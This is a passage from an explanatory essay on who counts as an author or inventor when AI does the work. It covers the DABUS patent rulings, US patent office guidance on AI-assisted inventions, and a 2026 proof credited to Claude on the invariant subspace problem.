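Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, tried the opposite rule and required an AI to be the first author of every paper. This was useful as an experiment because everyone could see which work the organisers attributed to machines, but people still had to answer for the papers.

### Who can be an inventor?

Patent offices face a similar question when they decide who should receive exclusive rights. Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, applied in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor and said no person had invented either product.

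In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that only a human can be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The court said it wasn't ruling on inventions that people make with AI's help. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler in 2023, but said the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed that he was the inventor and had used his AI system, DABUS, as a tool. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor, but in 2024 it allowed Thaler to name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but its patent office didn't examine the substance of applications.

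These courts were interpreting patent statutes, so their rulings are little help in deciding who or what came up with the container. Patents exist partly to encourage people to invent things and publish how they work, and DABUS doesn't need that encouragement, though its owner might.

The US patent office has changed its approach to inventions that people make *with* AI. In February 2024 it required at least one person to have contributed significantly to each claimed invention, and it adapted a test for joint human inventors to judge significance. In November 2025 it replaced that guidance and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, so the test for joint inventors applies only when more than one person is involved. The office now asks whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they formed in their mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".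 This standard is much closer to the accounts that require mental abilities than to the gap account.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it gives her one that works. She had a goal beforehand, but no definite idea of the molecule until she read the answer. Courts would not normally call her the inventor if a colleague had told her the structure, but the patent office does not treat an AI as a colleague. It seems that either she invented a molecule she didn't think of, or it has no inventor and can't be patented. Applicants in her position therefore have a reason to play down what the AI did.

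### A paper signed by Claude

The paper with Claude's name on it concerns the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, nearly every point moves, but the line through the poles stays in place. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace because the spin maps it into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a finite number of dimensions, every linear transformation that uses complex numbers keeps some line in place. This lets mathematicians break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces.

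The problem is whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. More exactly, it is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page proof that the answer is no, which constructs an operator with no such subspace.

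According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the paper claiming the counterexample credits the work to an internal research version of Claude. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the proof and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version of the proof, and three proof checkers accepted it. The audit also established that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had long known of similar examples in Banach spaces, a broader class, so a proof about those would have added much less.

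If that description is accurate, Claude bridged a gap that mathematicians had specified decades earlier. The proof also looks like an expression of competence, since the researchers could follow and confirm its reasoning. Clark and Khosrowi would give some of the credit to the people who trained Claude and those who built the proof-checking software. Credit for the Riemann proof may need to be assigned differently because Alpöge worked on it with Claude, but readers can't learn how they divided the work from a headline that mentions only that AI helped.

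Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reported the day after the release that the machine check had succeeded and that it was now the scientific community's turn. Mathematicians can know that the theorem is true whether or not Claude has any standing. They may still want someone to correct the text, answer questions about earlier work and say how much guidance the model had.

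If a mathematics journal followed the medical editors' rules, which it doesn't have to, the paper would have no author on a strict reading. Claude could not be an author because it can't be accountable for the paper. The researchers could be accountable, but reading a finished proof and improving its presentation might not count as a substantial contribution. The journal could solve this by stating separately that Claude found the proof and which people vouch for it.
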